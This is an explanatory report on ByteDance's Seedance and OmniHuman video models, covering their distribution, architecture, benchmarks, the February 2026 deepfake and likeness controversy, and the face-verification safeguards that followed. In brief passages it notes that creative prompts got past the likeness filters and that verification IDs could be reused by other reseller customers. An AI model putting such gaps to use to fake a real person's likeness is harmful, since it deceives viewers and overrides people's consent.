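# ByteDance's generative video models and TikTok's labelling of AI content

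## ByteDance's video models and the products that use them

ByteDance, a technology company based in Beijing, created two very large short-video apps, Douyin for mainland China and TikTok for most other countries. A research division, ByteDance Seed, builds the company's AI models, including several that make lifelike video of people. Other parts of the company put those models into editing apps, advertising tools and cloud services. TikTok adds an AI label to some posts to tell viewers that AI made or altered them. Whether a video made with ByteDance's own models gets a label depends on who made it, with which tool, and where they posted it.

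Video generation means producing new footage, often with sound, from a written description (a prompt) or from reference images, clips or recordings that set how a person, motion or voice should look or sound. Human animation is the narrower task of making a pictured person move and speak, typically from one photograph and a sound recording. Both kinds of tool can produce deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered media that show a real person doing or saying something they did not.

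Readers can easily confuse the model that generates a video, the product that offers the model, the resulting file, and the platform where somebody posts the file. Different companies can be responsible for each, as is now the case in the United States.

### Who runs TikTok in the United States

ByteDance used to own TikTok's US business outright, but Congress passed a law requiring it to sell or face a ban. On 22 January 2026, TikTok transferred its US operation to TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC, a new company controlled by American investors, as Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reported. According to Silver Lake's press release announcing the new company, the software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX each hold 15%, while ByteDance keeps 19.9%. An internal memo from TikTok's chief executive, which Axios' *Scoop* (2025)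 described a month before the closing, put the share held by affiliates of existing ByteDance investors at nearly a third.

According to Silver Lake, the venture has authority over trust and safety policies and content moderation for US users, and it retrains the recommendation algorithm on US data. TikTok's global business retains advertising, marketing and e-commerce in the US, and Fortune (2026) expected the arrangement to keep producing meaningful revenue for ByteDance. An AI-made advertisement is both advertising and content, and the press release does not specify who decides what notice such an ad must carry.

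After its US operations changed hands, TikTok replaced its single worldwide terms, which had included a few local paragraphs, with a dedicated US version on 23 January that names the new venture as operator (Duong and Naidu, 2026). A commitment in TikTok's terms for other countries therefore may not apply to American users. Outsiders have had little information with which to judge the new operator's conduct. In a letter of 29 May 2026 to Adam Presser, who runs the venture, Senator Markey's office (2026) said the venture had disclosed little about its safeguards, though the senator was worried about Chinese influence over the algorithm rather than AI video.

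CapCut, ByteDance's video editor, also falls under the venture for American users. CapCut's (2026) US licence agreement names TikTok USDS Joint Venture as the other party and treats Pippit, a related tool for making marketing material, as part of the same platform. A copy of the privacy policy in TooLongDidntRead's *CapCut Privacy Policy* (2026) shows that it still named the venture as the operator of both in mid-April. It is less clear whether the venture controls Dreamina, ByteDance's AI creation service for users abroad. The Ledger's *Dreamina Drops the USDS Wrapper, Effective Date Unchanged* reported that Dreamina's privacy policy had replaced the venture's name with that of Bytedance Pte. Ltd., in Singapore, and interpreted this as a transfer of control. But the Singapore text directs American users to a separate US policy, so the newsletter may only have compared two regional versions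 of the same document.

The press release does not mention the video models, and ByteDance has continued to launch them under its own name. An American who generates a clip in CapCut is using a ByteDance model in a product that the joint venture operates.

### The models in order

In February 2025, ByteDance's researchers presented OmniHuman-1, a human-animation model built on Seaweed, the company's earlier general video-generation model. Given one image of a person and a driving signal such as speech, OmniHuman-1 produces a video of that person talking, singing or gesturing. ByteDance's main commercial line, Seedance, began with version 1.0 in June 2025, and version 1.5 pro followed in December.

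Seedance 2.0 appeared over the weekend of 7 and 8 February 2026. PetaPixel's *A New AI Video Model From ByteDance is Making Waves* (2026) highlighted its ability to produce several scenes in one clip while keeping the same characters and style. Users could prompt it with text, images, video or sound. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reported that it made clips of 4 to 15 seconds from up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips.

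ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 on 31 July 2026. According to its launch notice, *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), the new version doubled the length of a single clip to 30 seconds and raised the reference inputs to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips. Users can also extend a clip repeatedly to make videos several minutes long, and can edit part of a video by specifying timestamps. A 4K version followed in October, up from a previous maximum of 1080p. ByteDance gave 20 studios and directors access to it, and one project made with it was planned for satellite television as early as November. The details about the 4K version come from EconoTimes' *ByteDance Gives 20 Global Studios and Directors Access to Seedance 2.5 4K* (2026), a short item from a small news site, so they deserve some caution.

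Seedance 3.0 was still a rumour at the start of December 2026. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026) traced the release date to a social media post by the filmmaker Junie Lau and noted that ByteDance had not announced a schedule or any capabilities.

The name Doubao is confusing because ByteDance uses it for both its AI assistant app in China and a brand of models that its Chinese cloud service, Volcano Engine, sells to businesses. *ByteDance's Volcano Engine Supercharges AI Offerings With Major Model Upgrades* (zhangxinyue, 2025) lists a Doubao image-editing model and a Doubao interpretation model among the cloud service's July 2025 releases. "Doubao-Seedance-1.0-pro" is likewise the name of a model, which customers can use without the Doubao app. "Seedance 2.5 on Doubao" refers to the model inside the app.

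### Which users get which model

ByteDance distributes the same few models through a long list of products:

| Product | Users | Video models documented there |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao (the app) | The public in China | Seedance 2.5 |
| Jimeng | Creators in China | Seedance 2.5, OmniHuman-1 |
| CapCut (Jianying in China) | People editing video | Seedance 1.0 and 2.0 |
| Dreamina (Jimeng's international name) | Creators abroad | Seedance 2.5, OmniHuman-1 and 1.5 |
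| Pippit | Marketers and small businesses | Seedance 2.0 |
| Volcano Engine | Companies in China | Seedance 2.0, and 2.5 in 4K |
| BytePlus | Companies abroad | Seedance 2.0, OmniHuman 1.5 |
| Symphony | TikTok advertisers | Seedance 2.0, then 2.5 |

New versions tend to reach China first. Seedance 2.5 was available on Jimeng and Doubao Pro on launch day, while ByteDance promised access through BytePlus "soon". Version 2.0 reached the United States about two months after China. CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026) describes a staged release to paying users that started in seven countries, including Indonesia, Brazil and Mexico, and added the US on 7 April. The same notice announced the model for Dreamina and Pippit.

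CapCut probably matters most for scale. It reportedly has 736 million monthly mobile users, a figure that *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* repeats. However, only paying users can access Seedance 2.0 there.

A product's name doesn't reliably show which model made a particular file. According to CapCut's *OmniHuman 1.5 Review*, the AI video maker on CapCut's website runs on Seedance 1.0, the oldest model in the series. The menu on Dreamina's *Text to Video Generator* advertises Seedance 2.5 at the top of the page and offers Nano Banana, an image model from Google, further down. Some of what people make in Dreamina therefore doesn't come from ByteDance's models.

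Companies with no visible link to ByteDance also resell its models to their own customers. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that Higgsfield.ai charged $0.30 per second of Seedance 2.0 video. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, lists Seedance 2.5 among the third-party models that developers can call from their own software. TanStack's *BytePlus*, the documentation for a programming toolkit, explains how to connect an application to ByteDance's international model platform and request Seedance video. People using an app built this way may not know whose model it uses, and neither TikTok nor CapCut runs the app.

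### Advertisers on TikTok

TikTok offers Seedance to advertisers through Symphony, a set of AI tools it introduced in 2024. It added Seedance 2.0 to the set in April 2026. Tubefilter's *TikTok is turning ByteDance’s AI video generator into a brand’s best friend* (16 April 2026) says that ByteDance was at first slow to bring AI video generation to TikTok because of public scepticism about AI.

Version 2.5 reached advertisers much faster. TikTok announced it for them on 3 August, three days after the model's launch (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok rolls out Dreamina Seedance 2.5*). Advertisers could now generate 30 seconds at a time and upload up to 50 reference files, up from nine. ByteDance's own notice lists 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips, which also total 50, so advertisers seem to have received the model with its full range of inputs.

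In a further update on 9 November, TikTok added "the latest" Seedance models to Symphony Agent, one of the tools in the set, according to *TikTok updates its AI video ad tools* (Hutchinson, 2026). The article gives no version number, but its figures of 30 seconds and 50 references match those from August, which suggests that the model was still 2.5. TikTok also released a new version of Symphony's API, which lets advertisers generate TikTok ads from within their own creative software.

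### How OmniHuman became a product

ByteDance first presented OmniHuman only as research. The project's web page, *OmniHuman-1*, said the team offered no service or download anywhere and advised visitors to be wary of fraudsters. By 28 August 2025, Dreamina (2025) was promoting OmniHuman to the public as a way to make a speaking avatar from a script and a photo. Neither page gives a launch date, but the model must have become available at some point in the roughly six months between them.

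Version 1.5 was available within another month. A guide from Dreamina (2025), dated 26 September, explains how to use it. Users upload a picture of a character, choose the Avatar Pro or Avatar Turbo setting, pick a ready-made voice or upload a recording, and write instructions for how the figure should move. CapCut says both settings require a paid subscription.

The original OmniHuman-1 also reached the public. *How to generate OmniHuman-1 lip sync video*, an undated hobbyist guide from Stable Diffusion Art, directs readers to Dreamina to use it. The evidence that Jimeng offers it is weaker. An article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu says Jimeng's "digital human" feature runs on OmniHuman-1, but the article promotes Kling, a competing video generator, and mentions Jimeng only for comparison. Businesses abroad can get version 1.5 through BytePlus. Picsart, a photo- and video-editing company,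 lists version 1.5 in its *ByteDance* documentation as a model that turns a portrait and an audio clip into a talking or performing video.

### Ordinary TikTok users

It is less clear whether TikTok offers any of these models to people who are not advertisers. The obvious candidate is AI Alive, which turns a still photograph into a short video inside TikTok Stories. TikTok presented it as its first photo-to-video tool. FOX 10 Phoenix's *TikTok releases new AI-powered image-to-video feature* explains how to use it but names no model. ByteDance's launch notice for Seedance 2.5 names Jimeng and Doubao Pro, then refers only to "other platforms". The company does not appear to have disclosed which model AI Alive runs on, and owning suitable models is weak evidence that it used one of them. The documented route for ordinary users is to generate a video in CapCut or Dreamina, save the file, and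 upload it to TikTok like any other clip.

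## How the models work and how real the results look

The ByteDance models that generate video in CapCut, Dreamina and advertising tools probably all work in much the same way. Seaweed, OmniHuman and the early Seedance versions are all diffusion transformers. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a video remains. The transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, calculates what to remove at each step.

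### From noise to video

Raw video contains too many pixels for a transformer to handle directly, so another network, the variational autoencoder (VAE), compresses it first. According to ByteDance Seed's technical report *Seedance 1.0* (2025), the Seedance VAE reduces each block of video 16 pixels wide, 16 pixels high and four frames long from 3,072 colour values to 48 numbers. The transformer treats each set of 48 numbers as one token, or unit of input. When the transformer has finished, the VAE converts the tokens back into pixels. This limits how realistic the video can look, because any fine detail the VAE can't reproduce will be missing from every clip.

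Attention layers in the transformer update each token using information from other tokens. This helps a face or a shirt stay the same from one frame to the next, but it takes a lot of computation. *Seaweed-7B* (2025), ByteDance Seed's report on its general video model, estimates that a five-second clip at 720p easily exceeds 100,000 tokens. Seedance 1.0 reduces the computation by splitting the work between layers that compare tokens within a frame and layers that compare them across frames.

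ByteDance's researchers trained both OmniHuman models and Seedance 1.0 by flow matching. They name the method without printing a formula, but the usual version mixes a clean video with noise along a straight line:

z_t = (1 − t)·x + t·ε

Here x is the compressed clean video, ε is random noise of the same size, and t is the share of noise, from 0 (clean video) to 1 (pure noise). The result, z_t, is the partly noisy video. During training the network receives z_t and must predict the direction from the video to the noise, which is ε − x. Training adjusts the network to reduce its average squared error:

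L(θ) = E ‖ v_θ(z_t, t, c) − (ε − x) ‖²

In this formula, L is the error to be reduced, θ is the network's adjustable parameters, and v_θ is the direction the network predicts. The conditions c are the inputs that guide the result, such as a prompt, a photograph or a recording. E is the average over training videos, noise samples and values of t.

To generate a video, the model starts with pure noise and repeatedly takes a small step against the predicted direction. If the video were a single number, with a clean value of 2 and a noise value of −1, the direction would be −1 − 2 = −3. The halfway mixture is 0.5, and subtracting half the direction gives 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, the clean value. One jump like this rarely works for real video, because many different clips could correspond to the same noise and the network predicts an average of them, which would look blurred. Smaller steps let the model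 converge on one clip.

Each step takes computing time, so developers also train faster versions that approximate the original's output in fewer steps. With this and other optimisations, Seedance 1.0 could make five seconds of 1080p video in 41.4 seconds on an Nvidia L20 chip.

### What it took to train Seaweed

Seaweed-7B has about 7 billion parameters. ByteDance used 665,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips to train it, equivalent to running 1,000 chips for 27.7 days. The researchers considered this a modest amount of computing for a video model and reported that Seaweed-7B matched or beat some much larger models.

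The researchers collected on the order of 100 million clips, averaging about eight seconds each. They trained the model first on still images, then on images and video together at increasing resolutions. Next they fine-tuned it on 700,000 clips that human annotators had selected for visual quality. This improved colour and style but often made motion and body structure worse. To correct this, the researchers had the model generate four videos per prompt, asked annotators to pick the best and the worst, and trained the model towards the preferred results. These models therefore learn partly from human taste, which matters for interpreting their popularity with viewers.

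### How OmniHuman animates one photograph

*OmniHuman-1* starts from a trained Seaweed model, which could already turn text into video. The paper doesn't give that model's size, so it may not have been the 7-billion-parameter version. The researchers added speech, body pose and a reference image as ways to control the video.

OmniHuman uses an existing audio network, wav2vec, to extract features from recorded speech. It combines the features for each frame with those of neighbouring frames, so that the mouth can reflect the sounds just before and after. It feeds the resulting audio tokens into every block of the transformer through cross-attention, which lets the video tokens use information from the audio tokens.

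OmniHuman takes in pose more directly. A small network encodes a sequence of maps showing where the joints should be, and the model stacks the result onto the noisy video at the transformer's input. Poses are optional, and an ordinary talking clip needs only an image and audio.

The reference image goes through the same VAE as the video. OmniHuman then places the image's tokens alongside the video's tokens, so attention can carry the person's appearance and the background into each frame. To distinguish the reference image from the video frames, the researchers set the time part of the image's position code to zero. This approach adds no parameters, whereas many earlier systems used a second copy of the whole network to process the reference image.

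Training took place in three stages. The model first learned to make videos of people from text and a reference image, then with speech added, and finally with pose as well. The researchers followed two rules for mixing these signals:

- Tasks with a strong control signal can benefit from data that is only good enough for tasks with a weaker one.
- The stronger the signal, the smaller the share of training in which it should appear.

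The first rule addressed a shortage of suitable data. After ordinary quality filtering, the team had 18,700 hours of video of people, but only 13% of it, about 2,430 hours, also passed the filters for lip sync and visible poses. To train a model on speech and pose alone, the team would have had to discard the rest. The speaker's lips might not match the sound in those clips, or the body might be partly hidden, but the clips still show how people move, and OmniHuman could learn from them using text and images.

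The second rule keeps the model from relying too heavily on pose. Pose specifies movement almost completely, whereas the same spoken sentence can go with many different gestures. When the researchers used pose in 80% of training and then supplied only speech, the figures barely changed position. With pose in 20%, they gestured too intensely and sometimes had malformed fingers. The team settled on 50%. One sentence in the paper ranks the signals in the opposite order of strength, but the training schedule treats pose as the strongest.

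### Tests of OmniHuman

To find the right amount of speech data, the researchers ran a blind test in which 20 people compared 50 samples from three versions of OmniHuman. The version with a 50% audio ratio won 69.57% of the overall choices. The version trained only on data that met the strict speech and pose requirements won 17.93%, and the one with a 10% audio ratio won 11.59%. Viewers even preferred the 50% version to the strictly filtered one for lip sync, by 53.62% to 30.43%. This is good evidence that the video excluded by strict filtering was useful for training. The test compared OmniHuman only with itself, so it did not measure whether viewers would mistake any of the clips for real footage.

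OmniHuman-1 beat rival models on most automated measures. The talking-portrait tests used 100 videos from two public collections, CelebV-HQ and RAVDESS. OmniHuman had the best lip-sync score on both, with 5.199 on CelebV-HQ against 4.849 for the runner-up, Loopy. The exception was Fréchet video distance, which compares the statistics of generated clips with those of real ones, with lower scores being better. OmniHuman was ahead on this measure on RAVDESS, but on CelebV-HQ it scored 46.393 to Hallo-3's 42.125.

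The gap was larger for gestures. In tests on 269 half-body videos, OmniHuman scored 47.561 for variation in hand movement, nearly double the 24.733 of CyberHost, an earlier model from some of the same researchers. More varied movement isn't necessarily more natural, but OmniHuman also scored slightly higher for hand quality.

Jiang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *OmniHuman-1.5*, tried to make gestures fit the meaning of speech as well as its rhythm. They added two language models that can also interpret images and sound. The first infers the character's personality, emotion and intent from the photograph and recording, and the second writes a shot-by-shot plan of expressions and actions for the video model to follow. In longer videos, the second model can check the latest frames and revise the rest of the plan.

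The team also changed how the model uses the photograph. Earlier models trained with a reference image taken from the same video they had to produce, so they learned to reproduce that exact image somewhere in the output, which made their figures stiff. Jiang and colleagues removed the reference image from training and trained the model to continue from, or lead up to, real frames. When a user supplies a photograph, the model treats it as though it were the last frame of the clip, which preserves the person's identity while restricting movement less.

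### What each Seedance version added

Seedance 1.0 could produce several shots in one clip while keeping the same characters. During training, each shot had its own detailed caption, and the model's position codes marked where one shot ended and the next began. The base model produced video at 480p, and a second diffusion model then added detail at 720p or 1080p.

Seedance 1.5 pro added sound. Users of earlier models had to add speech or effects afterwards, which were hard to match to the picture. According to the paper *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025), the new model used a transformer with two linked branches to generate sound and picture together. It could match lip movements to several languages and Chinese dialects. ByteDance's own evaluators found it better than Google's Veo 3.1 at Chinese speech but considered OpenAI's Sora 2 more emotionally vivid.

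Version 2.0's mixed references let users combine a character from a photograph, a dance from a video and a voice from a recording. The model could also edit or continue an existing clip. Version 2.5 introduced the 30-second clips. ByteDance says it also worked on skin, eyes, lighting, object textures and colour saturation in that version to reduce the "overly artificial look" of AI video.

ByteDance has become less open about how the models work. The Seaweed-7B researchers disclosed the model's size and the computing power used, and the Seedance 1.0 team described its architecture and training stages at length. The technical report *Seedance 2.0* (2026) is almost entirely about evaluation. ByteDance calls the architecture unified, efficient and large-scale, but does not disclose its design, the parameter count, the training data or the computing power used. Outsiders therefore can't tell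 how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from a larger model or more data.

### Realism, preference and faithfulness

Realism means how hard it is to tell a clip from camera footage. Viewer preference means which clip people would rather watch, so a beautiful cartoon can win a preference vote without looking real. Faithfulness means how closely a clip matches the face, voice, motion or image that the user supplied. Even a lifelike video is unfaithful if it shows the wrong person. A convincing deepfake needs both realism and faithfulness, but few of the published scores measure either one on its own.

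ByteDance's benchmark, SeedVideoBench 2.0, mostly measures quality and obedience to instructions. Raters scored clips from 1 to 5, with these results for videos made from text:

| Measure | Seedance 2.0 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | 3.75 | 3.10 (Kling 3.0) |
| Following the prompt, picture | 3.43 | 2.81 (Sora 2 Pro) |
| Aesthetics | 3.67 | 3.36 (Kling 3.0) |
| Audio quality | 3.63 | 2.88 (Seedance 1.5) |
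| Matching sound to picture | 3.75 | 2.91 (Seedance 1.5) |
| Following the prompt, sound | 3.56 | 2.92 (Sora 2 Pro) |

Motion is probably the closest measure of realism, because it covers physical plausibility and whether bodies stay stable. Nearly 98% of Seedance 2.0's clips scored at least 3 for motion, which ByteDance counts as usable, but only about 10% scored 5. When given a starting image, the model averaged 2.87 for everyday physical reactions. The researchers also acknowledge small deformations, visual noise, and lip-sync errors when several people speak. Experts reviewed the subjective qualities blind, but ByteDance chose the prompts and categories, so the size of its lead is somewhat uncertain.

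The benchmark tests faithfulness separately. Seedance 2.0 scored 3.18 out of 5 for matching a subject shown in an image and 3.35 for one shown in a video. When raters supplied an image and a sound recording together, its score fell to 2.37, though Kling 3 Omni scored only 2.05. Copying an appearance and a voice at once was apparently still difficult in early 2026. Faithfulness can also conflict with lively motion. In tests of transferring movement from a reference video, Kling 3 Omni preserved the supplied opening frame much better than Seedance (4.31 to 2.71), but its subsequent motion was weaker.

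### What the Arena votes measure

Arena, a public platform created by researchers from UC Berkeley, provides a more independent comparison. Its users see clips from two unnamed models and vote for the clip they prefer. On 8 April 2026, Seedance 2.0 led the text-to-video ranking with 1450 points, against 1371 for Google's Veo 3.1. On the standard Elo scale, that 79-point lead implies that Seedance would win about 61% of pairings. For videos made from a starting image, Seedance led xAI's Grok Imagine by 29 points, which implies a win rate of about 54%.

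Viewers liked Seedance best, but would still have chosen Veo in roughly four out of ten pairings. Arena had marked the Seedance scores as preliminary, and the text-to-video score was based on only 2,702 votes.

The April ranking is a poor guide to the standings in December, especially because ByteDance has since released version 2.5. Models can lose their lead quickly. In June 2025, Seedance 1.0 topped both video rankings at Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm that runs a similar public vote. By early 2026, ByteDance's own raters were giving its successor, Seedance 1.5, the lowest motion score of the six models they tested on text-to-video.

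### Whether people can tell

While evaluating Seedance 2.0, ByteDance asked people to tell the model's clips from real video. It used their answers to tune the model's visual style, but *Seedance 2.0* does not report the results. A useful result would include both the share of generated clips that people took for real and the share of real clips that they took for generated. With only the first figure, someone who called every clip fake would appear to be a perfect detector.

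There don't appear to be published error rates, for people or for automated detectors, on Seedance or OmniHuman clips specifically. The closest evidence comes from *TREND-10K* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which 180 students rated 10,000 videos, including some made with Seedance 1.0, 1.5 pro and 2.0. At least 15 people rated each video from 1 to 5 for technical quality, aesthetic quality and visible traces of AI. The students were told that a beautiful video could still look strongly AI-generated. They agreed more about AI traces than about aesthetic quality, which suggests that impressions of artificiality are fairly consistent and more than a matter of taste.

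The published results don't separate Seedance from the other generators. The researchers told the students to rate how artificial a video looked and not to guess its source, so the ratings can't show how often they would have guessed wrong. All the students were aged 20 to 25 and had the same nationality, and older viewers might notice different things.

Jia and colleagues also trained software to predict the ratings. KVQ, the best model at predicting the ratings for AI traces, ranked videos in nearly the same order as the students did, with a correlation of 0.913, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Such software can measure how artificial a video looks, but it isn't a deepfake detector, because it should also rate a generated clip as real if the clip looks real to people.

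The students looked for clues such as overly smooth faces, unstable textures, drifting outlines and movements that defied physics. ByteDance says it worked on skin and textures for Seedance 2.5, which came out too late to be included in the study. The ratings may therefore make ByteDance's current clips seem easier to spot than they are.

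## Real people's faces and voices: misuse and safeguards

An AI video of a real person can raise three separate complaints. It may deceive viewers about what happened. It may use a person's likeness, meaning their recognisable face, body or voice, without their consent. Or it may copy a character that a film studio owns. These complaints have different victims and need different remedies, though news reports often merge them. For example, a label can prevent deception, but it doesn't address the use of someone's likeness without consent.

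A digital double can deceive viewers even if the person it depicts agreed to the use of their likeness. *Seedance 2.0 Real Human*, a guide from the AI workflow tool ComfyUI, explains how to make one. The user uploads a portrait, opens a link from ByteDance and completes a liveness check, which confirms that a live person is in front of the camera. This takes less than a minute and produces a reusable identity code. Later photos only have to match the same face, so the person doesn't approve each new script.

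ByteDance's demonstrations of OmniHuman-1 included videos of Albert Einstein and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Few viewers would mistake a new video of Einstein for real footage, but he could not consent to it, and whether his heirs can object depends on local law. Huang is alive, and people could more easily believe a fake speech by him.

A model may also generate a face that happens to resemble a real person. Even if nobody intended the likeness, that person's acquaintances could be fooled. Automated filters can also wrongly flag invented faces as real people. APIYI, a company that resells access to ByteDance's models, publishes instructions for customers whose AI-generated characters trigger the filter for real people.

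Viewers of an openly labelled celebrity parody know the video is fake, but the celebrity may still object to the use of their face. If the celebrity is an actor shown as a famous film character, the studio may object as well. The label can also disappear when someone reposts the clip.

When ByteDance presented OmniHuman-1 in February 2025, these problems were mostly hypothetical. Biometric Update's *ByteDance releases new generative AI model OmniHuman* treated the model as a technical advance and described the Einstein and Huang videos without reporting any misuse. ByteDance offered no public access at the time, so outsiders could not make their own videos with it. A year later, ByteDance let the public try Seedance 2.0 straight away.

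### The February 2026 controversy

Seedance 2.0 entered open testing on Jimeng on Saturday 7 February. Two days later, Pan Tianhong, founder of the Chinese technology outlet MediaStorm, posted a video about it. TechNode reported that after Pan uploaded a photo of his face, the model produced speech in almost exactly his voice, although he had supplied no recording. According to Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool*, the model also recreated his office and showed him from behind. Pan called the results "terrifying".

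A photo of a face doesn't contain enough information to reproduce a voice this closely, let alone an office. ByteDance most likely trained the model on Pan's own videos, so his face was enough for it to generate his voice and the office too. ByteDance has not disclosed the training data, so this is a guess. If it is right, people with many videos online are much more exposed to this kind of voice copying than people who have rarely been filmed.

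ByteDance suspended the feature. The same Monday, Jimeng's operators said they would no longer accept realistic photos or videos of people as references. Jimeng and Doubao also began requiring users to record their own face and voice before creating a digital avatar. Sixth Tone described the ban more narrowly, as a block on celebrity faces combined with an identity check for users who wanted to appear in their own videos.

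These restrictions did not stop the celebrity clips. On 11 February the filmmaker Ruairi Robinson posted a clip on X of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt, and said he had made it with a two-line prompt in Seedance 2.0. If Robinson used only text, a ban on reference photos would not have prevented the clip. The Australian magazine Information Age described other clips showing Will Smith, Tom Hanks, Spider-Man, and Bryan Cranston as Walter White in *Breaking Bad*. In China, people shared fight scenes featuring the Hong Kong actor Stephen Chow, whose agent publicly asked whether the scenes were infringing.

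On 12 February the Motion Picture Association (2026), the trade body for the major Hollywood studios, accused ByteDance of using American copyrighted works "on a massive scale". Its statement did not mention actors' likenesses, but the actors' union SAG-AFTRA condemned the unauthorised use of its members' voices and faces and said that Seedance disregarded "basic principles of consent".

The Cruise–Pitt video became the best-known example in a dispute about copyright, but the main issue it raises is the use of real people's likenesses. Robinson said openly that AI had made it, and viewers recognised the two actors rather than any studio's character. Kimberlee Weatherall, a professor at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she was more concerned about harm to real, identifiable people than about commercial harm to companies like Disney.

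Disney was the first studio to send ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026). On 16 February ByteDance responded that it respected intellectual property and would "strengthen current safeguards", according to AFP's *ByteDance vows to boost safeguards after AI model infringement claims* (2026). It promised to prevent unauthorised use of intellectual property and likeness "by users". ByteDance did not answer when Information Age asked whether it had trained the model on copyrighted material. The European Commission's IP Helpdesk noted that the company had not explained what it would change.

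Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony also sent cease-and-desist letters in the days after the launch. The Motion Picture Association sent its first such letter to a major AI company on 20 February, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). The association gave ByteDance until 27 February to confirm in writing what steps it had taken.

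The association also rejected the idea that users were to blame. It argued that ByteDance itself had trained the model on the studios' films and released it without guardrails, making infringement a "feature, not a bug", Davies reported in *Hollywood studios escalate dispute over ByteDance's 'pervasive copyright infringement'*. In March two US senators, Marsha Blackburn and Peter Welch, told the company to shut Seedance 2.0 down. In their letter, quoted in the press release *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down 'Seedance 2.0'* from Blackburn's office, they called the company's promises a "delay tactic".

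### CapCut's safeguards

ByteDance reportedly shelved the model's launch outside China because of the dispute, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 goes overseas after Hollywood copyright clash* (2026). CapCut eventually released it abroad in stages. After the first seven countries, it added markets in Africa, South America and the Middle East on 25 March, Europe on 28 March, Japan on 31 March and the United States a week later.

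Before the release, ByteDance's safety and intellectual property teams tested the model with an outside red-teaming partner, whose job is to try to get a system to produce content its rules forbid. CapCut did not name the partner or publish the results, so outsiders can't tell how often the attacks worked or whether ByteDance fixed the weaknesses they exposed.

CapCut also stopped users from making videos out of images or videos that contain real faces. This is probably the most useful protection for private people, because the model is unlikely to have learned their faces in training. Someone who wants to fake a video of a neighbour therefore needs to supply a picture, since a written description would produce a similar-looking stranger at best. The rule protects celebrities less, because the model may have learned their faces and be able to reproduce them from just a name or a good description.

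CapCut described the rule as a restriction for the "initial rollout", so it could relax the rule later. The rule covers images and videos but does not mention sound recordings, which Seedance 2.0 also accepts as references. It also affects people with honest purposes. CapCut promotes the model as a way to correct users' own footage, but much of that footage will have faces in it.

For protected characters, CapCut uses blocking technology, monitoring, user reports and direct cooperation with rightsholders. This can work well for Spider-Man, because the studio can tell CapCut exactly what to look for. A private person has no such arrangement and may not find out about a video until it has spread.

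CapCut also blocks prompts and source material that break its rules, and checks generated videos before users see them. The prompt check can catch a request that names Tom Cruise, and the video check can catch his likeness even if the prompt never named him. Neither can easily catch misuse of a private person's face, because the software would have to identify the person and establish whether they had agreed.

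These filters do not catch everything. The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) cited tests in which creative prompts still produced characters that evoked a real person or copyrighted figure without exactly reproducing them. The article did not say who ran the tests or how often the prompts succeeded. CapCut's remaining measures, including watermarks, help people identify a video after it is made.

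It is unclear whether CapCut kept the ban on uploading real faces for Seedance 2.5. In *Giving creators more control with Dreamina Seedance 2.5* (2026), CapCut announced the model for subscribers over 16 in Europe, Asia, the Middle East and South America, leaving the United States out of the first rollout. CapCut prohibits unauthorised use of likeness in the notice and promises prompt blocking, moderation and user reporting, but it neither repeats the ban nor says it has lifted it.

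### Other ways to reach the models

*ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* listed face blocking as applying "via CapCut", but other companies' documentation suggests that ByteDance applies it more widely. InVideo, an online video-making service, tells customers that the model's provider restricts realistic human faces in images and videos. Adobe's *Generate videos with Seedance* (2026), updated in July, says that its Firefly service refuses reference files containing real faces, but that users can still generate people by describing them in text.

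Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud service in China, appears to have a similar rule, with an exception for people who consent. The most detailed account comes from APIYI, which sells access to Seedance and so has a commercial interest in making the process sound easy. According to APIYI, the person in the picture must log in to their own Volcano Engine account and pass a liveness check. The system then compares every new upload with that person's face. For a video, it checks one frame per second and rejects the whole file if any of those frames fails. APIYI's guide mentions only Seedance 2.0 when it describes the face filter, so it is unclear whether version 2.5, which APIYI also sells, has the same restriction.

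Once a picture passes the check, it gets an ID, and anyone who obtains that ID can use it to generate videos through the same reseller's channel. APIYI tells customers to keep these IDs secret, because Volcano Engine can't check which of the reseller's customers is using one. A person who agreed to appear in one customer's videos could therefore end up in another customer's videos.

BytePlus, the equivalent service for companies abroad, seems to work similarly. Yingtu AI's *Seedance 2.0 Human Face* (2026) says a customer invites an actor to authorise the use of their likeness, and the actor then completes a real-person check. BytePlus also has a filter that can block pictures, voices and videos resembling public figures. This account comes from another vendor's blog, so it is weaker evidence than BytePlus's own documentation would be.

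| Service | Real faces in reference files | Route for a consenting person |
|---|---|---|
| Jimeng and Doubao | Refused since February 2026 | Live recording of face and voice |
| CapCut | Refused for Seedance 2.0; unclear for 2.5 | None announced |
| Volcano Engine | Refused for Seedance 2.0 without verification; unclear for 2.5 | Liveness check, then face matching |
| BytePlus | Verification needed | Invitation, then real-person check |
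| ComfyUI | Verification needed | ByteDance liveness check, then face matching |
| Adobe Firefly | Refused for Seedance 2.0 | None; the guide suggests another model |

Companies that resell the models can also set their own rules. Runway (2026), a video-generation company, offers Seedance 2.5 and screens users' inputs and outputs. Its policy forbids using a real person's image, video or voice without permission, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Real Person Likeness Without Permission*. That rule is broader than CapCut's face restriction because it also covers voices, but a user can falsely claim to have permission, and a liveness check is harder to get past that way.

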